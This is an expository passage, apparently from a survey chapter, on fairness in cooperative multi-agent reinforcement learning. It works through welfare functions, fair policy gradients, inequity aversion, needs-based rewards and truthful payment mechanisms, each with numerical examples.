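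In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) propose replacing the sum with a fairer formula. They point out that this is transparent, because anyone can see from the formula what the system optimises. The members can also be different from the agents. In a network of traffic lights, the agents are the lights, but the designer cares about the drivers' waiting times.

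### Four ways to score a group

A welfare function turns the list of members' returns into one number. Zimmer and colleagues call it fair if it has three properties:

- Efficiency: an outcome that gives some member more and no member less scores higher.
- Equity: moving reward from a better-off member to a worse-off one, by less than the gap between them, raises the score. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.
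- Anonymity: swapping two members' returns leaves the score unchanged.

A definition of fairness needs efficiency because, without it, giving everyone nothing would score as well as giving everyone 100. The plain sum satisfies efficiency and anonymity but not equity.

Four alternatives to the sum are common:

- Max-min welfare is the lowest return in the group.
- Nash welfare is the product of the returns. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, an objective that network engineers call proportional fairness.
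- Generalised Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so that the worst-off member counts most.
- Alpha-fair welfare is the sum of Rᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α) over all members, or of log Rᵢ when α = 1. It equals the plain sum at α = 0 and approaches max-min as α grows.

Suppose one joint policy gives three members returns of 10, 10 and 1, while another gives them 6 each. The Gini weights here are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

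| Welfare function | (10, 10, 1) | (6, 6, 6) | x at which (x, x, 1) ties with (6, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 18 | 8.5 |
| Generalised Gini | 5.5 | 6 | 11 |
| Nash (product) | 100 | 216 | 14.7 |
| Max-min | 1 | 6 | never |

Only the sum favours the unequal outcome. The last column gives the return that each of the two better-off members would need for the unequal outcome to score as well as the equal one. Under Nash welfare, each would need almost 15 to make up for the third member's return of 1. As α increases, alpha-fair welfare starts to favour the equal outcome just below α = 0.5, and at α = 2 no gain to the two better-off members could make up for the third member's low return.

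Generalised Gini welfare has all three properties if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing. Nash welfare and alpha-fair welfare with α above 0 also have them if all returns are positive. Max-min strictly satisfies only anonymity. It gives (1, 1, 1) the same score as (10, 10, 1), and its score doesn't change after a transfer that doesn't affect the poorest member.

The choice between these functions matters in games like Clean Up, where the group may earn most when some members specialise in unrewarded work. It makes no difference in the common fund, where they all rank full contribution first.

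### Fairness over a whole episode

The plain sum of the members' returns is easy to learn because it splits into time steps. Summing the members' rewards at each step and then across steps gives the same number as summing their returns, so an ordinary algorithm can use the group's total at each step as its reward. The fair functions don't split this way. If two members take turns collecting one apple per step, the product of their rewards is zero at every step, yet after ten steps each has five apples and the product of their returns is 25. An agent trained to maximise fairness at each step would therefore learn to avoid taking turns.

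*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which the two kinds of fairness lead to different actions. Two members have earned 10 and 0 so far, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 for the lower value and 0.2 for the higher, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours the even split. The final returns would be (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so counting past rewards favours giving all 10 to the second member.

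The best action therefore depends on what each member has already received, which the state of the game may not show. One remedy is to add these running totals to each agent's observation and use the increase in the welfare score as the reward at each step. In the example, the score before the last action is 2, so the two actions earn rewards of 8 and 5. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that these increases add up to the final welfare score minus the starting one, so the problem becomes an ordinary one of maximising total reward.

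When outcomes depend on chance, a policy can be fair on average but unequal in every episode. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two members gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each expects 5, but one always gets everything. Siddique and colleagues argue for applying the welfare function to the expected returns. By that measure, the coin toss is perfectly fair. The step-by-step reward in the same paper adds up to the expected welfare of each episode, which is lower when members' returns are unequal. For these functions, the second standard is stricter, and it is the better choice if members play only once. The first may be enough if they play many times and their luck evens out.

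### How the training signal changes

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average in that situation. An action can have a different advantage for each member. Training on the plain sum adds these up with equal weight. With a fair objective, the chain rule of calculus gives each member its own weight:

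A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Here Aᵢ is the advantage for member i, and wᵢ is how fast the welfare score rises with that member's return, Rᵢ. For generalised Gini welfare, wᵢ is the weight for the member's rank. For alpha-fair welfare, wᵢ is 1/Rᵢ^α, which becomes 1/Rᵢ in the logarithmic case.

If three members have returns of 10, 10 and 1, their logarithmic weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Consider an action that lowers the first two members' returns by 0.3 each and raises the third's by 0.1. Its advantage under the plain sum is −0.5, so training makes the action less common. With the logarithmic weights, its advantage is −0.03 − 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.04, so training makes it more common. The third member's weight falls as its return rises.

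The first deep-learning methods for fairness did not fully use this signal. In FEN, which Jiang and Lu introduced in 2019, agents estimate the group's average return by passing messages. A controller in each agent then decides when to pursue its own reward and when to behave differently. Zimmer and colleagues object that FEN aims for a low ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which does not guarantee efficiency, and that it assumes all agents have equal access to resources.

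Their method, SOTO, optimises a welfare function directly and gives each agent two networks. The first learns to earn reward for the agent's own users and recommends actions to the second, which learns to raise the welfare score. Each agent calculates its own advantages and shares them with the others. In their experiments, SOTO was more efficient and more equitable than earlier methods. But Dong, Li and colleagues later tested FEN and two versions of SOTO in three resource-sharing games, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), and all three methods collected less in total than agents that learned only from their own rewards.

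### Logarithms and the altruism threshold

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* combines Nash welfare with an adjustable altruism weight a. Agent i maximises

log Rᵢ + a × (sum of log Rⱼ over the other agents)

At a = 1, all agents have the same objective, the logarithm of Nash welfare. Each return is an expected return from a given starting position, and the formula takes the logarithms before averaging over positions, so an agent that does badly whenever it starts far from the orchard can't fully make up for it by doing well when it starts nearby.

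The paper proves that when T > R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once a reaches

log(T/R) / log(R/S)

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, the required weight is log 1.25 / log 4, or about 0.16. This is less than half the weight of 1/3 required when agents valued plain payoffs.

In the plain version, a threshold of 1/3 made cooperating the better choice whatever the other player did, whereas the theorem's threshold of 0.16 applies only when the partner already cooperates. If the partner defects, cooperating gives log 1 + a log 5 and defecting gives log 2 + a log 2, so cooperating is better only when a is above log 2 / log 2.5, or about 0.76. Between 0.16 and 0.76, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a kind of Stag Hunt. Using logarithms makes cooperation easier to maintain. It also makes cooperation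 harder to start, because logarithms give heavy weight to the lone cooperator's drop in payoff from 2 to 1.

For longer games, the researchers inserted the weighted advantages into two standard algorithms and called the results Fair MAA2C and Fair MAPPO. They tested both in Clean Up with seven agents. Each agent had its own networks and saw the 11 × 11 grid of squares around it. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so starting positions mattered.

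With a = 1, groups trained with Fair MAPPO reached about 120 apples per episode, divided fairly evenly. Groups trained on the plain sum levelled off near 40. Only two of their seven agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient of their apples was near 0.8, where 0 means equal shares.

Agents collected a third as much when trained to maximise the group's total as when trained on a different objective. The best policy for the total would collect at least as much as any other, so the agents trained on the plain sum must have learned badly. The researchers blame the credit assignment problem, which the logarithmic weights ease by reducing the influence of agents that already earn a lot. The weights also give an agent that has eaten almost nothing a strong signal when it finally eats, which probably helps it learn to harvest. But Guo and colleagues successfully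 trained agents on a common reward in Clean Up, an environment in the same software, so training on the plain sum doesn't always fail like this.

Among the Fair MAPPO groups, those with a = 0.7 collected the most apples. The fully altruistic groups (a = 1) collected the fewest and had the least equal distribution, although the Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every setting. Harvests also fell at a = 0.2, where agents had too little reason to clean. Fair MAA2C did best at a = 0.5, but its training was too unstable to support a firm conclusion. The apples grew back fast enough for seven agents to put little pressure on the supply, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when apples are scarce. There is also no proof that either algorithm converges.

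### Choosing how much fairness

A second paper by the same team, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), provides such a proof for a related method. The method trains all agents on alpha-fair welfare, so the designer can choose any setting between the plain sum and max-min. It uses trust-region learning, which limits how far a policy can move in one update so that estimates made under the old policy remain roughly valid. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each update takes account of those just before it.

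If the value estimates are exact, no round of updates lowers the group's fair score, and the score converges. The policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the shared objective, but that equilibrium can be a bad outcome. For example, in the version of Clean Up where two agents have to clean at the same time, it is an equilibrium for nobody to clean, because an agent that cleans alone achieves nothing.

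The team tested two practical approximations, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, in Commons Harvest and Clean Up with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They compared these with the earlier Fair MAPPO and with the same algorithms trained on the plain sum. In Commons Harvest, agents trained with every method learned to keep apples on the map until the end of the 500-step episode. Agents trained with the fair versions collected slightly more apples than their plain-sum counterparts and divided them more equally, and a higher α generally meant more equality. In Clean Up, the gain in apples was minimal, and Fair MAPPO, which has no such proof, seemed to do better. With every method, agents in Clean Up still used their beams on each other 50 to 100 times per episode.

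Performance got worse when α was above 1 because the weights became very unequal. The method adds a small constant, 0.1 in these experiments, to every return before calculating the weights. An agent with an expected return of 0 then counts about 10 times as much as one with an expected return of 10 when α = 0.5, about 100 times as much when α = 1, and about 1,000 times as much when α = 1.5. At the highest setting, the whole group's training depends on noisy estimates for its worst learner. Smaller updates helped only partly. Max-min is the limit of this family as α increases, so it is a risky training objective even for a designer who agrees with it in principle. Dong and colleagues found that agents trained on max-min, or on a softened version of it, failed to learn efficient policies in Cleanup and Harvest with three or five agents.

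### Adding fairness after training

Some designers already have trained agents and would prefer not to start again. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, leave the agents as they are and change how a central arbitrator allocates resources among them. Their framework, GIFF, works in four steps:

1. Each agent reports its Q-values, the long-term returns it expects from each action it could take.
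2. For each action, the arbitrator calculates the fairness gain, which is how much the chosen welfare function would rise if that agent's running total grew by the Q-value and nobody else's changed.
3. It compares this with the average gain if a competing agent took the resource instead. The difference, multiplied by how much better the action is than the agent's worst option, gives a correction.
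4. It scores each action as (1 − β) × Q-value + β × (fairness gain + δ × correction), and picks the feasible allocation with the highest total score.

The designer sets β, the weight on fairness, and δ, the strength of the correction. Suppose two agents with totals of 9 and 1 compete for a resource worth 1 to either, and fairness is measured by the sum of the logarithms of their totals. The resource would raise that sum by log(10/9), or 0.11, if it went to the richer agent and by log 2, or 0.69, if it went to the poorer. The correction then lowers the richer agent's claim and raises the poorer one's.

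Kumar and Yeoh prove that, if the Q-values are accurate and no agent loses reward, the sum of the separate gains is never greater than the real improvement in fairness. For alpha-fair welfare, the two are equal.

The effect of the correction is clearest in their smallest test, where four agents share one job for 100 steps. The agent that holds the job earns 1 per step, but nobody earns during a step in which it is handed over. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100 and the other three get nothing. Constant turn-taking gives only 50. The best fair schedule has long shifts and gives each agent 24, for a total of 96. Without the correction, the first agent never gave up the job, even with all the weight on fairness, because keeping it always raised the welfare score slightly and giving it up did not. With the correction, a search over β and δ found settings under which the agents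 came close to the best fair schedule, although they did not plan over the full 100 steps.

Kumar and Yeoh also simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan, using real requests from the morning rush between 8 am and noon. GIFF balanced service and fairness better than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. At high fairness weights, a variant of the earlier method made drivers' trip numbers more unequal than with no adjustment, while GIFF kept reducing the inequality.

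In a third test, GIFF assigned households to four kinds of homelessness support, using existing estimates of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. The test covered 38 ways of grouping the households, such as by race, gender or family size. For 90% of the groupings, GIFF could reduce the Gini coefficient of the groups' average risk by 60%, though this somewhat increased the overall risk. This shows that the allocation rule is flexible, but it isn't evidence about learning agents, since the test involved no training.

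### How much efficiency fairness costs

Optimising a fair objective can reduce the group's total reward. In the three-member example, choosing (6, 6, 6) gives up 3 of 21 units, or 14%. In the job-sharing game, the loss is only 4% if the agents take long shifts but 50% if they swap constantly, so it depends on how the group achieves fairness as well as on how much fairness the designer wants.

In learned games, optimising for fairness can substantially reduce the total reward. Siddique and colleagues, in the paper on inference-time alignment, trained a single agent to harvest four crops with different values and growth rates, and treated the crops as the group's members. When trained on the plain sum of rewards, the agent earned 700, nearly all from one crop. The same algorithm trained on generalised Gini welfare earned 483, or 31% less, but the reward from the least-harvested crop rose from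 almost nothing to 52. Training on a fair objective doesn't guarantee a fair policy, however. With A2C, another standard algorithm, training on Gini welfare had little effect on the total or the imbalance between crops.

They also tried steering the trained agent without changing it. A separate network scored each action for fairness, and the agent became more likely to choose high-scoring actions. Its total rose to 804, and the standard measure of inequality fell. But the least-harvested crop still yielded only 0.03, so max-min welfare had barely improved.

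In Clean Up, by contrast, fair training raised the total. But it did so by correcting poor learning, and a better algorithm for maximising the plain sum might remove that advantage. A designer should therefore expect a fair objective to lower the total once the agents learn well, and should decide in advance how large a reduction to accept.

### What the designer has to know and control

A more basic objection is that someone has to train all the agents and know all their returns. Dong and colleagues argue that forcing every agent to share private information or join a central scheme is impractical. Agents may be offline, and those that share information may be exploited.

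Their alternative lets agents choose whether to join a federation, a shared policy built from the members' own policies. Members then adjust their policies towards the shared one. In the three resource games, agents that stayed out earned less reward than those that joined. The group's total reward was lower when half the agents joined than when all of them had to. The fairness term penalises differences from the average reward at each time step, so it counts turn-taking as unfair.

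Getting honest reports is also difficult if the agents have different owners. Under the logarithmic objective, an agent that reports half its true return doubles its weight in everyone's training. GIFF relies on reported Q-values, so an owner could gain by exaggerating them.

Xu and colleagues' method assumes that rewards are positive and that agents can see the full state of the game. The fines in Hughes and colleagues' games break the first assumption, and an agent fined often enough ends with a negative return, which has no logarithm. Adding a constant to every return avoids the error but changes the result. For example, adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above leaves the incentive to defect unchanged but moves the two thresholds from 0.16 and 0.76 to 0.20 and 0.58.

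The sum, max-min and generalised Gini welfare all require one unit of reward to mean the same for every member. Nash welfare doesn't, because it multiplies members' rewards together, so doubling one member's rewards doubles the product for every outcome and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. It still requires a meaningful zero for each member, which the designer has to set using information other than the rewards.

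## Starting from what each member needs

A welfare function treats two members with the same return as equally well off, which may be wrong if their needs differ. In the common fund, full contribution gives each of the four members 2 units. Suppose one member needs 2.5 units and the others need 1 each. Equal division leaves that member short and gives the others twice what they need, although the 8 units would cover the group's total need of 5.5.

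Members can differ in what they want, what they give up by cooperating, and how much reward they can get from their position. A robot with a nearly empty battery gains more from a charging slot than one with a full battery. An agent that starts far from the orchard gets fewer apples for the same effort. A method that ignores these differences may equalise the wrong quantity.

### A reward made of several needs

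Yang's innate-values model builds needs into the reward itself. It borrows from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who arranged human needs in levels from food and safety up to achievement. Each need k has a utility uₖ, which is a number for how well the last action served it, and a weight nₖ. The agent's reward is the weighted sum:

r = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₘuₘ

Designers often add up several terms like this with weights they have fixed in advance. In Yang's model, a neural network sets the weights from the current state, so an agent could in principle care more about its health when it is badly hurt. Each step works as follows:

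1. The agent observes the state. Its needs network produces the weights and its policy network chooses an action.
2. The environment returns a utility for each need.
3. The agent multiplies each utility by its weight and adds up the results to get its reward.
4. Training adjusts both networks to increase the total of these rewards. A third network estimates future utilities.

The last step has a weakness, because the needs network can increase the reward without any change in what the agent does. Suppose an attack has utilities of −2 for health, −1 for ammunition, 1 for survival time and 4 for kills. With equal weights of 0.25, the reward is 0.5, but if the network moves all the weight to kills, the same attack earns 4.

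Something similar happened in an earlier test with single agents. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, trained agents in scenarios from the shooting game Doom, with all four weights starting at 0.25. In two scenarios where the agent had to survive as long as possible, one version of the method reduced the weights on health, ammunition and the game's own reward to about zero and raised the weight on kills to about one. In a third, where the agent had to fetch a vest from the end of a corridor, the weights settled at about 0.6 for the vest and 0.4 for kills.

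These agents scored well, and Yang compares their behaviour to human bravery. But an agent that gives health no weight has stopped counting that need, which doesn't mean the need is met. Learned weights can shift toward whatever earns the most reward, so they are poor evidence of what an agent needs.

### From one agent to a team

For teams, Yang gives each agent its own estimate, Vᵢ, of the weighted utility it can expect from what it sees. The method then combines these into a value for the whole group, under the rule that the group's value never falls when one agent's value rises and the others' stay the same. There are two versions:

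- IVDAC-sum adds the agents' values together.
- IVDAC-mix passes them through a second network whose weights depend on the state and can't be negative. One agent's value can therefore count for more than another's, and by different amounts in different situations.

IVDAC stands for innate-value-decomposition actor-critic. In both versions, training compares the group's value with the rewards that follow and corrects all the agents' estimates together.

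The rule lets each agent safely pursue its own value only if its actions don't lower the others' values. This condition fails in the common fund, where a member gains by keeping its unit and the others lose.

Yang tested the method on small battles from the computer game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. When seven Zealots fought 32 Banelings, IVDAC-mix won most often, and IVDAC-sum also did better than three earlier methods. With three Marines on each side, the new methods were only slightly ahead. With a mixed squad of two Stalkers and three Zealots, both versions won more often and killed more enemies than the alternatives. Yang found that performance depended heavily on how the utilities were defined.

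Yang set out to balance group utility, system cost and members' needs, but these battles don't test that balance. All the units on a side share the goal of winning, so none has a reason to defect. Yang reports wins and kills, which don't show whether any unit met its needs or how much health and ammunition a victory used up. Yang also suggests that grouping agents with similar values would raise group utility and reduce costs, but doesn't compare such groups with mixed ones.

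### When equality pushes a member to defect

Members' positions matter more when their interests conflict. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studies asymmetric social dilemmas, in which every player is tempted to defect but the payoffs differ between players. In its example, two prisoners can each cooperate with the other or defect. A previous conviction adds five years to any sentence the second prisoner receives. The table gives the years in prison for the first prisoner, then the second.

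| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

Each prisoner saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the second prisoner betrays the first, the second gets five years and the first gets three, so someone comparing only their sentences would mistake the second for the victim.

Inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for being behind or ahead of the others, makes this comparison. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second is five years worse off than the first if it cooperates too, but only two years worse off if it defects. With an envy weight of e, defecting therefore shortens its sentence by one year and reduces its envy penalty by 3e. The reductions are the same if the first prisoner defects, so any envy at all makes the second prisoner more tempted to defect.

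Guilt has the opposite effect on the first prisoner, who is always ahead. If the first prisoner's guilt weight is above 1/3, cooperating is its best choice whatever the second does. The likely result is that the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, so the attempt at equality makes the exploitation stable. Together they serve eight years, one more than if both had cooperated.

Demir and colleagues propose three repairs. The first is to measure each agent against its own range of outcomes:

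adjusted score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For the first prisoner, one year in prison becomes (−1 + 3)/(0 + 3), or 0.67. For the second, six years becomes (−6 + 8)/(−5 + 8), which is also 0.67. The prisoners' scores are now equal when both cooperate, so neither envies the other. A prisoner who betrays a cooperator scores 1 against the other's 0, and a guilt weight above 1 outweighs the year saved by betrayal. In longer games, the method applies this formula to each agent's running score, using the lowest and highest values reached so far.

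The second repair gives a stronger social preference to agents whose actions affect others more. Demir and colleagues compare this to progressive taxation, because a flat tax that takes the same amount from everyone is hardest on those with the least. The designer chooses a factor that multiplies each agent's envy and guilt weights.

With the third repair, agents no longer need to see everyone's rewards all the time. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's adjusted score. It updates the estimate directly when the other agent is in view, and otherwise copies the most recent estimate from an agent it can see.

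### Testing the repairs

Demir and colleagues built asymmetric versions of two games. In Coins, a red and a blue agent earn reward for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other's colour reduces the other agent's reward by 2. In one version, one agent earned 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5, with the penalties scaled to match. In another, after an agent took the other's coin, only coins of the taker's colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Harvest works like Commons Harvest, with ten agents. Five either earned three times as much per apple as the rest or had a wider beam for knocking others out of play.

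In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, but the agent with the larger rewards still took some of its partner's coins. With the repairs, both agents learned to collect only their own colour, and did so faster.

Harvest showed more clearly how equality can go wrong. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents incurred such heavy envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Among agents with a social value orientation, which aims for a set ratio between an agent's reward and the others' average, the low-reward agents seem to have closed the gap by aiming their beams at the high-reward ones. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. With the repairs, the low-reward agents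 went back to harvesting and the difference in time out of play disappeared.

The repaired agents had all three changes at once, so these results don't show how much each one contributed. The researchers also set the influence factors by hand. In Harvest with inequity aversion, for example, the factor was 6 for high-paid agents and 4 for low-paid ones.

A deeper problem is that the adjusted score takes each agent's range as given, so an agent that earns half as much per apple counts as fully satisfied on half the income. This is reasonable if the agent needs less, but not if it needs just as much and has been put in a worse position.

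Sometimes members can take turns in the worse position instead. Mohamed and colleagues tried this in Escape Room, where some agents have to pull a lever, at a penalty to themselves, before the others can leave. Each agent recorded everyone's estimated returns over many episodes and gave less weight to its own gains if it had been ahead. The agents then shared the lever-pulling, which the same ones had done every time before.

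### Efficiency, comfort and fairness

A group can also try to spread discomfort fairly, which requires a measure of discomfort. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, studied groups in which each agent chooses one plan from a short list, such as a household's electricity schedule for the day. Every plan has a discomfort cost. The agents try to minimise

w₁G + w₂L + w₃U

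where the three weights add up to 1. G is the group's inefficiency, measured here by how unevenly the total load is spread. L is the agents' average discomfort, and U is its standard deviation, which measures unfairness.

L and U can change independently. If four households have discomforts of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. If all four have a discomfort of 2, the average is still 2 but the standard deviation is zero. The agents can calculate both without publishing anyone's individual cost. They form a tree and pass up running totals of their discomforts and of the squares. In the first example these totals are 8 and 28, which give U = √(28/4 − (8/4)²) = √3. The agents then revise their choices over repeated rounds. The method optimises over fixed lists of plans and doesn't use reinforcement learning.

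The researchers tried 5,151 combinations of weights on artificial data, on schedules for 5,600 electricity users and on trips by 1,000 bike-share users. When the agents optimised efficiency alone, some had much more discomfort than others. When they optimised comfort alone, discomfort was low and even, but they did not coordinate at all. Optimising fairness alone evened out the discomfort while keeping much of the efficiency.

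How much fairness could improve depended on the data. In the electricity data, unfairness dropped sharply when the agents optimised for both fairness and efficiency. Nikolić and colleagues are inconsistent about the bike-share data. They report that discomfort was evenly spread from the start, which left little to improve, but conclude that pursuing efficiency alone overburdened a small group of users.

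The weights are also hard to interpret. Inefficiency was numerically much larger than the other two costs, so it dominated the result at most settings. The trade-off was easiest to control with weights between 0.9 and 1. Giving two objectives a weight of 0.5 each therefore doesn't make them equally important.

The main weakness is that discomfort was measured without asking the residents. For electricity, a user's recorded schedule had a discomfort of 0. Swapping 15 randomly chosen pairs of values in it gave 0.93, and shuffling the whole day gave 0.99. A household that runs its dishwasher at night and one that goes without heating in the evening could have the same score.

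### Asking members what they value

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn members' priorities from their choices. As in Yang's model, each member's reward is a weighted sum, but the parts are shared values such as safety and comfort, and the weights must fit the member's stated preferences. This removes the incentive to shift the weights towards whatever is easiest to earn.

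The method works in four steps:

1. Members compare pairs of behaviours. They say which is better on each value and which they prefer overall.
2. A network learns a score for each value from these answers. All members share these scores, because the method assumes that they largely agree on what counts as safe or comfortable.
3. The algorithm sorts members into groups with similar priorities. It assigns each member to the group whose weights best predict its choices, adjusts the weights, and repeats.
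4. It trains a policy that can act on any set of weights, shows members examples of the resulting behaviour, and uses their answers to improve the scores and groups.

Suppose a firefighter's first plan scores 0.8 for professional conduct and 0.2 for saving lives above all else, while a second plan scores 0.2 and 0.8. A member who gives conduct a weight of 0.7 and saving lives a weight of 0.3 values the first plan at 0.62 and the second at 0.38. A member with the opposite weights prefers the second plan, even though both agree on every score.

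The researchers tested the method with simulated members. In a firefighting task with 15 members and five sets of priorities, the method used the groups it had learned to predict about 97% of members' overall choices in new comparisons, against 92% for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 members and three values, it predicted 91%, against 89% for the earlier method. These members had 14 different sets of priorities, which the method summarised in four to six groups. It was less accurate about what the values meant, and matched members' judgements of comfort only 75% of the time.

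People might find the questions tiring. Each simulated member supplied 100 comparisons for each value and another 100 overall before the policy started training, though Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications would need fewer. The method also produces a separate policy for each group. If the groups share one road or one fire engine, someone still has to decide whose priorities to follow, which again means choosing between welfare functions.

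### Comparing one member's needs with another's

To make that choice, the designer has to compare needs between members, and their rankings of the outcomes are not enough. If everything mattered ten times as much to one member, its ranking would stay the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make each member's weights add up to 1, so the weights show how a member divides its concern among the values but not how much it has at stake.

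Any scale for comparing members involves a similar choice, and reasonable scales can give different results. Suppose one member can earn between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 2, and an outcome gives them 5 and 1. The second member is worse off by 4 in raw reward, but Demir and colleagues' adjusted score puts both halfway up their ranges. We can't tell from the rewards which scale is right, because a narrow range may mean either that a member needs little or that it can't get what it needs.

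Agents can also estimate each other's rewards by imagining themselves in the other's place, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents do. This works less well if the agents get reward from different things, because an agent that gets no reward from comfort will estimate no loss when another is uncomfortable.

Setting a minimum for each member avoids some of these problems. Checking whether a household has enough power to keep medicine cold doesn't require comparing its feelings with a neighbour's. But someone has to choose the minimums, and if the group can't meet all of them, it still has to decide which shortfall is worst.

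### Making honest reports worthwhile

Even if everyone accepts the same scale, members may exaggerate their needs. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for vehicles or drones that need collision-free routes. A central system chooses the routes that minimise the total cost of travel, but only the agents know how much each step costs them. An agent that overstates its cost can get a better route while another gets a worse one.

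Mechanism design is the study of rules that give self-interested participants a reason to be honest. The standard solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose agents A and B both want to use a narrow passage. Whoever gets it arrives in two steps, and the other takes a four-step detour. Arriving is worth 20 to each. A step costs A 3 and costs B 2, so the best plan gives A the passage. A ends with 20 − 6 = 14 and B with 20 − 8 = 12. Without payments, B can claim that a step costs it 5. The system then gives B the passage, which raises B's welfare to 16 and lowers A's to 8.

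With payments, an agent that takes the passage has to cover the other's loss. A's presence makes B take two extra steps, a loss of 4, so A pays 4. If B lies to get the passage, A has to take two extra steps, a loss of 6, so B pays 6.

| | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No payments, both honest | 14 | 12 |
| No payments, B exaggerates | 8 | 16 |
| Payments, both honest | 10 | 12 |
| Payments, B exaggerates | 8 | 10 |

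B now does better by telling the truth. So does A, which would end with only 8 if it understated its cost and had to take the detour.

With payments and honest reports, however, the two agents keep 22 between them after paying 4 to the system, less than the 24 they had when B lied and nobody paid. They gain only if that money is spent on something they value. It can't be refunded to whoever paid it, because that would cancel the incentive to report honestly.

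The payments also discourage lying only if the best available plan is chosen, and finding that plan takes too long when there are many agents. Approximate methods usually make lying worthwhile again. Friedrich and colleagues solve this by fixing a smaller set of plans that no agent's report can change, then choosing the best plan in that set. One of their methods draws random priority orders and plans the agents' routes one at a time in each order. They tested their methods with up to hundreds of agents.

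Honest reports still don't guarantee a fair result. An agent with a low cost per step may have to take the detour every time. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, therefore reject plans that they consider unfair before choosing the one with the highest total. They charge an agent its critical bid, the lowest reported cost at which it would still get its route, multiplied by the number of steps. In the example, A keeps the passage as long as it reports more than 2, so it pays 2 × 2 = 4, the same as before. (This assumes that both plans pass the fairness test and that the agent on the detour pays nothing.)

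Anand and colleagues state without proof that honesty is always the best strategy under this rule, but the claim fails after a small change to the example. If the detour takes three steps, A's presence costs B only 2, but the critical-bid rule still charges A 4. Using the passage then costs A 10 in travel and payment, while the detour would cost it 9, so A does better by understating its cost.

Agents can also exploit the fairness test by lying, because it relies on the same reports. In the four-step detour example, the system might reject any plan in which the agents' welfare differs by more than 5. With honest reports, giving A the passage passes the test (14 for A and 12 for B), and giving it to B fails (8 and 16). If B claims a cost of 4 per step, the first plan appears to give 14 and 4 and fails, while the second appears to give 8 and 12 and passes, so B gets the passage. Even the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves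 payment, calculated over the plans that passed, would charge B nothing, because no permitted plan is better for A. Anand and colleagues tested how quickly and how often their search found fair routes, but not whether agents could gain by lying.

Payments also don't solve the problem of comparing needs. A report of 3 per step shows what an agent would pay to save a step, and for people that amount depends on how much money they have. A may be willing to pay more than B because its delivery is urgent, or only because it is richer.

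## Leaving agents self-interested and changing the rules

Besides encouraging honest reports, payments can make cooperation the better choice for an agent that cares only about its own reward. This matters when agents have different owners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde imagines independently deployed agents that buy services from one another, share resources and divide up work on a platform whose designer may have little control over their goals. As with built-in altruism, owners have little reason to tell their agents to be generous if the agents earn more without the instruction. Tewolde therefore proposes redesigning the interaction so that a selfish agent would choose to cooperate.

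### A fine in the common fund

Suppose the four members of the common fund agree that anyone who keeps their unit pays 0.6, split equally among the other three. The table gives one member's payoff.

| Others contributing | Contributes, no agreement | Keeps, no agreement | Contributes, with agreement | Keeps, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
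| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Keeping the unit still saves the member 0.5, but it now costs 0.6, so contributing is better by 0.1 whatever the others do. Any payment above 0.5 has this effect. With eight members, the payment has to be above 0.75.

If all four members contribute, nobody is fined. Under reward exchange, members had to hand over more than half of what they earned even when everyone cooperated. But with the fine, someone has to see who contributed and collect the money, and all four members have to sign.

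### Contracts in Markov games

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extended this idea to Markov games by adding a negotiation before the game starts:

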